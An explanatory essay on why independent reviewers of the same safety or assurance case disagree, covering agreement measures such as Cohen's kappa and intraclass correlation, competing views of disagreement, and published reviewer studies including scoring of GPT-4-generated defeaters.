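# Disagreement among reviewers assessing the same assurance argument

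## Assurance arguments, how they are reviewed, and how agreement is measured

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a required property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Standards and regulations require such cases for systems such as cars, rail signalling, nuclear plants, military equipment and oil and gas installations, and somebody then has to judge whether the case succeeds. Independent reviewers of the same case often report different flaws, and sometimes they differ in how confident they are that the system is safe. How much this matters depends on what they disagree about and on how one measures agreement, since the usual measures can give very different numbers for the same pair of reviewers.

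### The parts of an argument

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim, a body of evidence and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. This assurance argument is the newer part, since older guidelines mostly specify the evidence and leave the reasoning unstated. For example, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, requires developers of the most critical software to meet 71 objectives but doesn't explicitly explain why those objectives are sufficient. The author of an assurance case has to supply that explanation, which reviewers can then challenge.

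Many developers draw the argument as a diagram. One widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

Suppose a company wants to run a self-driving cart in one of its warehouses. A rectangle at the top of the GSN diagram, called a "goal", holds the claim "The cart is acceptably safe to operate in Warehouse 4". A line with a hollow arrowhead runs from it to a context element, which describes the warehouse as having one level floor, trained staff and no visitors. A parallelogram below the top claim holds the strategy, "Argument over each identified hazard". Lines with solid arrowheads lead down from the strategy to two more rectangles,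 which hold the subclaims "The cart stops before it hits a person" and "The cart does not shed its load". Three circles at the bottom each refer to a piece of evidence. The subclaim about stopping has two of these, a report of 200 braking trials with a dummy and a fault analysis of the sensor that detects people. The subclaim about the load has one, a report of cornering tests at full weight.

By drawing those lines, the author asserts that the two subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the top claim, and that the evidence is enough to establish each subclaim. The working group stresses that using the notation does not make this true, so the reader has to decide whether it is. The argument is inductive, as assurance arguments generally are, so true premises make its conclusion probable but not certain. Someone can always think of another circumstance in which the cart passes every test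 and still hurts someone, and a reviewer has to judge which of these to pursue.

### What reviewers do and what they produce

The people who read an argument critically range from its author's colleagues to certification bodies, auditors and regulators. The same group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists the key decisions that a case should inform: acceptance of the safety concept and requirements, acceptance inside the company, acceptance by a customer, and approval by a regulator or similar authority. A review is an approval gate if a rule forbids a system to proceed until the reviewers have accepted its case.

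Practitioners rely heavily on review even when no regulator is involved. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber used their professional networks to recruit and interview 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common ways of assessing confidence were review (often by peers), comparison against checklists, and the use of defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods to quantitative ones, and named subjectivity as one of the barriers to assessing confidence.

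The working group divides review into stages. The reviewer first identifies the argument, which can be laborious when the author's prose obscures it. The reviewer then checks its form for problems such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, and software can do some of these checks. Next, the reviewer asks whether the reasoning is explicit enough for anyone to judge. The reviewer criticizes the argument itself only after these steps, and then checks whether the cited evidence exists and supports the claims. The later stages take more effort and more knowledge of the domain, so they leave more room for two competent reviewers to disagree.

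The group lists attributes that a reviewer should probe when criticising an argument, and the cart's argument could be challenged on several. If the braking trials used an earlier version of the software, their relevance is doubtful. The argument has no subclaim about battery fires, so its coverage is incomplete if the battery can catch fire. The trials and the sensor analysis may share a mistaken model of how people walk about a warehouse, which would make them less independent than they look. A cart that stops five centimetres short of the dummy satisfies its subclaim, but only by a small margin. "Acceptably safe" is vague because the author gives no threshold. Each of these problems counts as a defect once a reviewer reports it.

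A review can produce a list of defects, a level of confidence in the top claim (in words or as a probability) and a verdict, such as accept or reject. Two reviewers can agree on one of these and disagree on another. Suppose Reviewer A objects to the old software version and the missing battery hazard, Reviewer B objects to the vague top claim and the thin stopping margin, and both reject the case. They have reached the same verdict with no defects in common. Alternatively, both might report only the old software version. A thinks the update is trivial, is 95% confident in the top claim and accepts the case, while B has seen small updates change how a vehicle brakes, is only 60% confident and rejects it. They could also both be 90% confident and reach different verdicts, because only A thinks 90% is enough for a machine that works beside people.

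### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two reviewers give the same judgment, divided by the total number of items. It works for verdicts, because each reviewer gives exactly one per argument, but not for defect lists, because nobody knows in advance how many defects there are to find.

For lists, the usual measure is the share of all reported defects that both reviewers found:

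shared defects ÷ (shared defects + defects only A found + defects only B found)

If A reports four defects in the cart argument and B reports three, with two in common, they have found five distinct defects and their agreement is 2/5, or 40%. Hertzum and Jacobsen devised this measure during the research behind *The evaluator effect*, for usability testing, in which evaluators list the problems in a computer interface. *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, by Lewis and Sauro, gives a real example from that field in which two evaluators found 14 and 17 problems, with 10 in common, for an agreement of 48%. With more than two reviewers, the analyst averages the agreement over all pairs.

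The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to decide whether "evidence out of date" and "braking trials used version 1.2" are the same defect, and a lenient matcher will report more agreement than a strict one. The score also leaves out defects that both reviewers missed, so a pair could score 100% by listing the same two defects while missing ten others.

Verdicts raise a different problem. If most arguments pass, two reviewers who never opened the files would still agree much of the time, provided that both were in the habit of accepting. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula as

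kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

where Ao is observed agreement and Ae is chance agreement, both as proportions. The top line is the agreement beyond chance that the reviewers reached and the bottom line is the most they could have reached. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0; kappa can drop below zero even when percentage agreement is high, if nearly all the items fall into one category.

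Take two reviewers who each give a verdict on the same 100 arguments:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 arguments, so Ao is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the arguments and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Ae is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The reviewers therefore achieved a bit more than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose instead that the mix of arguments is more even, so that both accept 40, both reject 40 and they split on the same 20. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60.

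The threshold for a good kappa is a convention. Lewis and Sauro use the Landis and Koch scale, on which 0.375 is "fair" and 0.60 is "moderate". McHugh, who writes for clinical and laboratory researchers, finds this kind of labelling too lenient and treats any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. The estimate of 0.375 is also imprecise. By McHugh's method, the 95% confidence interval for the table above runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, or from "slight" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. The interval is this wide even with 100 assurance cases, which is a large number for two reviewers to assess.

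The chance term is a modelling choice too. Cohen estimated it from how often each reviewer uses each category. An older coefficient, S, treats all categories as equally likely, which puts chance agreement at 0.50 for the table above and gives a result of 0.60 instead of kappa's 0.375. Neither model describes what reviewers do, since people who have read an argument are not guessing at random. For this reason, McHugh's advice to report percentage agreement and kappa together seems right. Kappa cannot be calculated for open-ended defect lists, however, because it requires a count of the items that neither reviewer flagged, and no such count exists.

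Confidence usually comes as a score, and for scores the common measure is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the items rated, as opposed to differences among the raters or random error. Several versions exist. In choosing one, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, explain, a researcher has to decide among other things between consistency and agreement. Suppose that A gives four arguments confidence scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and B gives the same four 50, 60, 70 and 80%. The consistency version ignores B's steady ten-point shortfall and comes to 1. The agreement version counts the shortfall as error and comes to 0.77. If an approval gate required 75% confidence, A would pass two of the arguments and B would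 pass one, so for approval the agreement version is the one to look at. (There are also versions for the average of several reviewers' scores, and these generally come out higher than the versions for one reviewer.)

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest reading values below 0.5 as poor reliability and values above 0.9 as excellent. They warn that a low value can mean either that the raters disagree or that the items hardly differ. If reviewers receive only well-prepared assurance cases, the cases will be similar in quality, and small differences between reviewers will be enough to lower the value.

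### Agreeing and being right

All of these measure reliability, which is how far reviewers give the same judgments, rather than validity, which is whether the judgments are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of one event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Likewise, two reviewers who accept the cart because neither thought about the battery may both be wrong. McHugh confuses reliability with validity at one point, reading percentage agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct. If two reviewers agree on 80% of verdicts, the share that either reviewer gets right could be well below 80%, because some of the verdicts they agree on may be wrong.

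Reviewers could realistically make the same mistakes. Rushby regards confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, as the main weakness of human judgment in evaluating assurance cases. An assurance case is written to persuade, so it may bias every reviewer in the same direction.

Checking validity requires a standard of correctness that does not come from the reviewers. Cohen wrote, in a line that McHugh quotes, that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". For a safety case, the obvious criterion would be what happens after the system goes into use, but serious failures are rare. Suppose "acceptably safe" means no more than one serious injury in 10,000 years of cart operation, and the company runs 100 carts for ten years, or 1,000 cart-years in all. If the cart only just meets the target, the chance of seeing no serious injury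 in that time is about 90%. If it is ten times as dangerous as the target allows, the chance is still about 37%. Ten years without a serious injury is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers who accepted the case were right. A single injury would not prove them wrong either, because the target allows for occasional injuries. When reviewers reject a system and it never runs, there is no operating record to show whether they were mistaken.

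Commercial aviation has a much longer record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty software requirements, which is decent support for the guidelines the industry had been using. But engineers use assurance cases partly to allow new kinds of system and new methods of assurance, and Rushby also notes that the old record's relevance to these is unclear. The record also does not measure how well individual reviewers perform.

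An experimenter can partly avoid the difficulty by planting known defects in an argument and counting how many each reviewer finds. This tests the validity of defect lists, at least for the kinds of defect planted. It does not show whether a verdict on a real system was correct.

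## Three views of what disagreement between reviewers means

Suppose Reviewers A and B both read the argument for the warehouse cart. A reports the old software version and the missing battery hazard, and is 95% confident in the top claim. B reports the vague wording and the thin stopping margin, and is 60% confident. The safety manager who receives these reviews could conclude that at least one reviewer got something wrong and that the procedure left too much to personal judgment. The manager could also conclude that the argument has four defects and that it was useful to have two reviewers. Or the manager could wonder whether either percentage is related to how often the cart will hurt someone. Each reaction has defenders in the literature on assurance cases, although several authors hold part of one view and part of another.

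### Disagreement as error

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) treat disagreement between reviewers roughly as measurement error. If two people measure the same table and get different lengths, at least one of them has made a mistake, and a better tape measure would help. They consider systems such as fleets of autonomous vehicles, whose safety cases must change as the systems do. A language model can quickly produce defeaters for such a case, but people must then sort the useful ones from the rest, which they do slowly and inconsistently.

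Their evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Viger and colleagues, in which two reviewers scored 172 defeaters generated by the language model GPT-4. The defeaters challenged the assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage. Each defeater had to state what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was and why it mattered. The reviewers gave each part 0 if it was missing or didn't comply, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. For example, one defeater stated that nobody had analysed the inner workings of a radar and machine-learning system, so its failures might be unpredictable. It scored 1 for "what" because the uncertainty was vague, 0 for "where" because it named no particular claim, and 2 for "why". Another competent reader might well score it differently.

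Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the three parts and the two systems. The lowest value was for the "why" of the cruise control defeaters. The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of these 75 defeaters (56%), while chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. Both reviewers gave most of them the top score, which lowers kappa, but 56% agreement is still low for a three-point scale.

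Rohlinger and colleagues conclude that scores like these are too subjective to be reproducible. They propose that software do the scoring, after being trained mostly on defeaters the two reviewers agreed on. They concede that the reviewers' biases can enter the training data, and suggest that later work combine expert and automated assessment. Their proposal covers only how to score defeaters, not whether to accept a whole safety case.

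Reviewers also work under handicaps that are worth removing, and some of their differences may come from how much of the documentation each of them understood. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which argues for automatic review of arguments in GSN, points out that most reviewers know a system less well than its developers do, while authors may write as if everyone knew it equally well. Reviewers who have had to extract the argument from the documents may also make only superficial comments on its presentation.

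Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, would leave less to judgment by making the argument more rigorous. Subclaims should logically entail the claim above them wherever possible, and reviewers should decide whether the whole argument is sound before anyone assigns it a probability. They argue that if the subclaims merely suggest the conclusion, the step contains an unstated doubt. Reviewers can then resolve that doubt in different ways.

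Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Holloway, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument is that Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Two fathers could argue for a long time about whether that is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists work out separately which facts about young men predict safe driving, and have other specialists check this work. The father would then only need to check that the specialists' findings apply to Tim and that the facts about Tim are true. Any remaining dispute about young drivers would be among specialists.

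They still call confidence a human judgment that cannot be reduced to one measurement. In their method, a case counts as sound only once human evaluators attest that the justifications are satisfactory, the evidence is weighty enough and the remaining doubts are negligible. Two evaluators could differ on any of these points.

### Disagreement as partial coverage

The tape-measure comparison works badly for lists of defects, because two different lists can both be correct. Suppose an argument has ten defects and each of two reviewers, working independently, has a 40% chance of noticing each one. On average, each reviewer finds four. Together they find 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the defects, or 6.4, and both find 0.4² = 16%, or 1.6. Their agreement is therefore about 1.6/6.4, or 25%, even though neither has reported anything false. A second reviewer is also most useful when agreement is low for this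 reason. If both had found the same four defects, their agreement would have been 100% and the second review would have added nothing to the list.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), used two reviewers to get a fuller list of defects than one would have produced. They wanted to classify the fallacies that occur in safety arguments, since an undetected fallacy can undermine the claim that a system is safe. A real fallacy that only one reviewer notices is as useful for that classification as one that both notice.

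Many of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also said that review, and the dialogue it starts between reviewers and authors, is essential to gaining confidence. One, however, thought the field relies too heavily on peer review.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold part of this view as well. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept that human judgment is fallible and prone to confirmation bias, and regard sceptical debate as the best defence. In the method's software, a reviewer who disagrees with a step attaches a defeater to it, stating what the author overlooked. Somebody then has to investigate whether the objection is right, and the answer stays on file for later reviewers with the same worry. This lets the two reviewers settle a specific question instead of comparing general impressions.

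In the arithmetic above, every reported defect was real. If A and B each add three imaginary defects, with no overlap, the combined list grows from 6.4 to 12.4, agreement falls to about 13%, and the author spends time on six problems that do not exist. Nobody can tell from low agreement alone whether reviewers are finding different real defects or inventing different false ones.

Combining reviews also works better for lists of defects than for confidence levels. The manager can send all four defects to the cart argument's author, but there is no similar way to combine 95% and 60%. Neither reviewer believes the average, 77.5%, and it hides the reason for the gap. One practitioner in the same interviews imagined two people putting totally different numbers into an assessment and asked, "who do we trust?"

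### Judgment without a track record

Correcting or combining reviewers' judgments helps with approval only if those judgments are informative about safety. Strigini's *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996) surveyed psychological research to find out how far engineers should assume that such judgments are informative.

Strigini describes expertise as a learned ability to recognise patterns. To acquire it, people must see a large and fair sample of problems, have information that bears on the answers, and find out which of their answers were right. Professional weather forecasters meet these conditions. They forecast often, soon learn what happened, and know that their employers score them, with some effect on pay and promotion. Their probabilities are well calibrated. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain.

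Safety assessors rarely get such feedback. Strigini imagines an expert who has analysed twenty products over a career and judged each of them very unlikely to cause an accident in the next fifty years. None has caused an accident yet, but this is only weak evidence that the judgments were right, just as ten years without a serious injury was only weak evidence in the cart example.

The problem is worse for very strict targets. To judge from experience that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), an engineer would need to have seen several similar products convincingly achieve this. Strigini thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who says such a system will miss its target, since that expert may well have seen similar projects fail. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's rejection should carry more weight than an acceptance when the target is this strict.

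Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors in a design or an analysis, because people are good at responding to cues they have learned. Experts may still miss unfamiliar flaws, and they have trouble spotting omissions. There is much less reason to trust them to estimate the probability of a rare event or to weigh many kinds of evidence into one overall assessment. If so, the manager should take A's and B's lists of defects more seriously than their percentages.

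Several studies in the survey found that experts performed badly. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked expert engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would collapse. The predictions formed two clusters. The embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% confidence limits the two groups had estimated. In another experiment, software engineers believed they found bugs more effectively by testing than by inspection, but the log showed the opposite. Many studies found that physicians' clinical judgments were inconsistent with one another and often invalid, and did not improve with experience or more information.

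Consulting engineers from both embankment clusters would at least have shown that something was wrong, which the reassuring agreement within either cluster would have hidden. Strigini would treat disagreement as a similar warning. It is normal on difficult questions, and no simple rule such as a majority vote can settle who is right. It gives the decision maker a reason to go back over the evidence and the reasoning, and probably nothing else. Consensus is little guarantee of correctness either, unless somebody has also examined how the experts reached it.

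Strigini acknowledges that the survey draws heavily on a 1982 collection that favours a pessimistic view of human judgment, and that most of the controlled studies used lay people. Some later researchers argued that people reason quite well about statistics when the problem is about counts of events rather than the probability of a single event. The survey is a good reason not to assume that safety reviewers judge well, but it does not show that they judge badly. Strigini (2004) similarly says in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases* that experts may be very accurate, but that assurance cases do not usually include evidence of this, such as a record of accurate judgments in similar circumstances.

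The remedies in the 1996 survey overlap with both of the other views. Experts should spell out their reasoning so that others can check it, and should replace intuition with formal reasoning where possible. When several experts are available, they should criticise one another's reasoning, because just combining their conclusions by formula would not remove a bias they all share.

### Whether calculation is more trustworthy

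One way to rely less on intuition is to calculate confidence from the parts of the argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques. Typically, an analyst scores the evidence at the bottom of an argument, and formulas combine the scores into a figure for the top claim. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of one statement from the probabilities of others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which can distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. The last uses weighted averages.

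The two NASA researchers first tried to reproduce each technique's worked example, to check that they understood it, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. (Diemert and colleagues wrongly describe this as "minimal success".) The researchers then changed the inputs or structure of these ten examples and, for nine of them, found a version that gave an implausible result.

One of these techniques, by Zhao and colleagues, came with an example in which engineers have eliminated two hazards and the analyst wants to know how confident to be that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete:

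| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An analyst who is almost certain that the list is incomplete would therefore still be 86% confident that the system is safe.

They also used a technique by Ayoub and colleagues to assess the same system twice, with equivalent evidence that was strong for most of the hazards and very weak for one. The first assessment counted nineteen system states as separate hazards, and the second counted them as one. Support for the top claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the argument went from acceptable to unacceptable. Two careful analysts could easily divide up the hazards in these two ways, and they would then reach opposite verdicts on the same system using this technique.

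The techniques' developers had offered little evidence that the results were trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment and one survey. In the experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale. When students repeated an assessment, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the technique's results differed from the students' by about as much. However, the experimenters had used the same answers to set up and test the technique. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would lead to more accurate assessments, but nobody had established that they could judge this.

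Graydon and Holloway want further validation before anyone uses such a technique to decide whether to put a critical system into service. People who apply it to the same argument should get similar results, and it should give similar results for different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Systems that receive higher confidence should have fewer accidents. Checking this would require a large historical record, but accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. Graydon and Holloway add that repeatability is not enough, since a technique that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable but useless.

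They criticize calculations and do not test how well reviewers judge without them. But if a reviewer reads an argument and announces 90% confidence, it is reasonable to ask for the same kinds of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that treating a calculated probability as the whole assessment is a mistake. They reply that their method avoids many of the problems because, among other restrictions, it calculates probabilities only for arguments that reviewers have already found sound. This restriction deals with the first example above, since nobody who was almost certain that hazards were missing would call the argument sound. It does not show that different reviewers would get similar results, or that the results would correlate with accidents.

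### Deciding before the validation exists

One objection is that somebody has to decide now, and the company cannot wait decades for a record of how well reviewers' judgments of warehouse carts turned out. Strigini grants this, writing that for some tasks "we have no other tool" than intuitive judgment.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes a similar position on numbers. It acknowledges that practitioners significantly doubt that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a safety case. It still adopts Assurance 2.0, because comparative judgments could be useful before a deployment decision even if the final probability is not. It leaves open whether they are useful enough to justify the effort.

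Graydon and Holloway do not accept that the lack of an alternative justifies using numbers of unknown quality. A number looks precise, so readers may trust it more than a verbal assessment with equally little support. Strigini adds that even results people know to be untrustworthy affect their decisions. Readers may therefore find it hard to treat a written probability as only a rough comparison.

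The objection is stronger as a defence of review in general. Keeping the cart out of the warehouse is also a decision, and workers may go on injuring their backs with loads the cart would have carried. But the need to decide shows only that someone must use judgment, not how much should depend on a single review. One of Strigini's suggestions is to make decisions robust to errors of judgment. For example, the company could first allow the cart into one aisle at walking pace, and extend the permission if nothing goes wrong.

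### Where the views part

The first question is how large the disagreement is. If reviewers of the same argument usually report most of the same defects and give confidence ratings within a few points of each other, there is little inconsistency to remove and little to gain from a second reviewer. Strigini's doubt would remain, because the reviewers would still have no record of being right.

If the disagreement is large, its source matters. Automating or standardising review makes sense if reviewers differ because they are tired, careless or short of knowledge. But the cart's assurance argument contains no definition of "acceptably safe", so A and B may be judging different claims, and each may be right about their own. In that case the author should rewrite the argument. An experimenter could partly separate the two causes by giving comparable reviewers a clearer version and seeing whether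 they disagree less.

Disagreement can also fall for the wrong reason. Suppose B is only 60% confident because B has seen small software updates change how a vehicle brakes. If B explains this and A comes down to 65%, they disagree less because A has learned something. If a scoring rule leaves out the software's history and puts both at 85%, they also disagree less, but nobody now has a reason to repeat the braking trials. This is a risk for software that learns mostly from cases on which reviewers agreed, since the disputed cases may be the ones where somebody noticed something unusual.

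The views differ most over whether agreement would show that reviewers were accurate. Rohlinger and colleagues test their software by comparing its scores with human reviewers' scores, so a score counts as correct when it matches a human one. Those who combine lists of defects need to assume only that most of what each reviewer reports is real, and an experimenter can check this to some extent by planting defects. There is no comparable check for confidence and verdicts, and Strigini would want to examine the reasoning behind a consensus before relying on it.

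## Whether independent reviewers find the same defects

Researchers have rarely asked two people to review the same assurance case separately and published what each found. Greenwell and colleagues did so for three real safety cases, and their two reviewers had at most 29% of their findings in common. The result depends heavily on how one counts, since for one of the cases the same pair of reviews can give an agreement of 7%, 14% or 52%.

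### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Greenwell and colleagues suspected that fallacies were common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the systems could follow. Two came from EUROCONTROL, an organisation that manages air traffic across much of Europe. One concerned a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically so that more could use the same airspace. The other was a preliminary study with two alternative arguments that all the airspace of EUROCONTROL's members would be safe under a single air traffic organisation. The third was an argument that the Opalinus Clay, a layer of rock in Switzerland, could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

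Two of the paper's four authors read each case separately. They read nine pages of GSN diagrams for the vertical separation case, two pages of diagrams for the whole-airspace case, and 22 pages of bulleted text for the clay case. Each reviewer highlighted any reasoning that looked faulty and wrote a short note on what was wrong with it. They then combined their notes and agreed on which ones described real fallacies. They judged the form of the arguments and took no view on whether the airspace or the waste store would be safe.

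Greenwell and colleagues call their two reviewers A and B, but these are not the pair who read the cart argument. The paper gives the number of defects each reviewer found and the total without duplicates. Subtracting that total from the sum of the two counts gives the number both reviewers found. For vertical separation, this is 15 + 18 − 29 = 4.

| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total without duplicates | Agreement |
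|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 29% |
| Opalinus Clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

A originally reported three fallacies in the clay case, but both reviewers later decided that one of them was valid reasoning.

Greenwell and colleagues thought the disparity between the reviewers was significant enough to discuss, even though they had not set out to measure consistency and gave no rule for how finely to divide defects or how to handle recurring ones.

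The missing rule matters most in the vertical separation case. Of the 29 fallacies there, 16 were labelled "using the wrong reasons", which means that the premises have no bearing on the claim. For example, one claim is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of its four premises is about validity. The others are that somebody has specified various parts of the training, which could be equally true of a bad training programme.

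Fifteen of these 16 fallacies were repeats of a single inference. B flagged all 15, while A flagged the first few and then chose to ignore the rest. B reported no other fallacies of this type, so the remaining one must have been A's. A reported five, so the other four must have been repeats. Those four were the only findings both reviewers reported in this case. Each also reported two pieces of ambiguous language, but they picked different ones.

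There are therefore at least three ways to count the same reviews. The second and third rows below are deductions from the published tables, and the second relies on the assumption that the remaining findings were all different.

| Way of counting | A | B | Both | Total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance the reviewers flagged | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| The repeated inference as one defect | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 7% |
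| A credited with all 15 repeats | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 52% |

The 52% is a fair measure of how many of the faulty steps both reviewers would have recognised as faulty. But someone repairing the argument needs to know how many different defects it has, and the second row is a better count of those. In that row, B's list, previously the longer one, shrinks to four defects, and the reviewers agree on one defect out of 15.

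The whole-airspace case has the highest reported agreement of the three. Both reviewers noticed that neither of its arguments dealt with interactions between regions, such as the handover of an aircraft between adjacent controllers. The airspace as a whole could be unsafe even if every region followed its own rules. This omission accounts for two of the four shared findings, one for each argument, and the other two concern ambiguous or misleading language. Every number in the published table for this case is even, possibly because the two arguments had the same flaws and the reviewers recorded each flaw twice. If so, they shared two defects out of seven, which is still 29%.

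The 0% figure for the clay argument is misleading. Both reviewers thought this argument was the most compelling of the three. B found nothing wrong with it, and the other reviewer found two omissions in 22 pages.

Agreement also varies with the type of fallacy, although the numbers are tiny. Across the three cases, the reviewers labelled five findings as omissions of key evidence, and only one reviewer noticed each (A four times, B once). This fits Strigini's expectation that experts have trouble spotting what is missing. However, both reviewers spotted the missing interactions between regions, which are also an omission in the ordinary sense. All five findings of red herrings (distracting, irrelevant points) came from A.

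A and B may have agreed on more passages than it appears, because one passage can contain several fallacies. In the whole-airspace case, A reported four red herrings that B did not, and B reported four language fallacies that A did not. If these were the same four passages under different labels, both reviewers would have objected to the same eight passages out of ten. They compared notes afterwards and would probably have noticed this, but Greenwell and colleagues do not list the passages, so readers cannot check.

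Of the findings in the three cases, 38 were each made by only one of the two reviewers. The tables show that the reviewers withdrew just one of these after comparing notes, though they may have dropped other comments before drawing up the tables. So a reviewer who had missed a fallacy generally accepted it once the other pointed it out. This weakly supports the view that reviewers disagree because each finds only some of the defects. The support is weak because the two were colleagues testing their own hypothesis that fallacies are common, and they had little reason to reject each other's examples. They also report no reply from the people who wrote the safety cases.

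### Estimating what both reviewers missed

If each reviewer missed many of the defects the other found, there are probably some that both missed. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture for this sort of problem. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then later make a second catch. If the second catch includes 40% of the marked fish, they infer that it includes about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

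Greenwell and colleagues do not make such an estimate, but their counts for the whole-airspace case allow one. A's ten findings are the marked fish, and B found four of them, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the defects, then B's eight findings are 40% of the total:

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The reviewers found 14 between them, so about six would remain.

This estimate would be rough even if the method suited the problem perfectly. With three shared findings instead of four, it would be 27, and with five it would be 16. An approximate 95% interval runs from the 14 already found to about 27.

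However, the method doesn't suit the problem perfectly, because it assumes that B was as likely to notice the defects A had missed as the ones A had found. The simplest way for that to be true is for all defects to be equally easy to notice, but the breakdown by type suggests they weren't. B found all four of A's fallacies of language and composition (the missing interactions), but none of A's six red herrings and omissions. If one applies the formula to language and to composition separately, the estimates add up to eight defects, exactly the number the reviewers found, so they seem to have missed none of these types. For red herrings and omissions, the formula gives no estimate because it requires dividing by zero. The figure of 20 comes from pooling these two groups.

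Several other assumptions are doubtful too, and they don't all push the estimate in the same direction:

- Some defects are obvious to everyone. Reviewers then share more findings than the method expects, and the estimate comes out too low.
- Reviewers may specialise, as A seems to have done with red herrings. They then share fewer findings, and the estimate comes out too high.
- A false finding by one reviewer adds to that reviewer's count without adding to the overlap, so it also raises the estimate.
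- The two reviewers knew about fallacies, and they picked cases that did not require expert knowledge of air traffic control. A defect that only a controller would recognise had little chance of appearing on either list, and the method cannot count fish that no net can catch.

Such numbers deserve little trust. For the nine pages of the vertical separation case, the three ways of counting findings give estimates of 68, 48 and 31 defects.

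Planting known defects would avoid most of these difficulties. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar controlled trials, in which students and professional engineers would mark which of several safety arguments were fallacious. Only some of the participants would use a list of common fallacies.

### Two experts scoring the same list

When reviewers judge a fixed list of items, one can calculate kappa. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which reviewers scored the "what", "where" and "why" of GPT-4's defeaters for the cruise control and CERN cases. Rohlinger and colleagues' proposal for automatic scoring is based on this experiment.

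Rohlinger and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for two reviewers' scores:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | CERN (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where the problem is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

All six agreement scores are below McHugh's threshold of 0.60. Agreement is highest on "where", probably because it is fairly easy to check whether a defeater names a particular claim. The reviewers agreed on both the "what" and "why" scores for only about 41% of defeaters (31 of 75 for cruise control and 40 of 97 for CERN).

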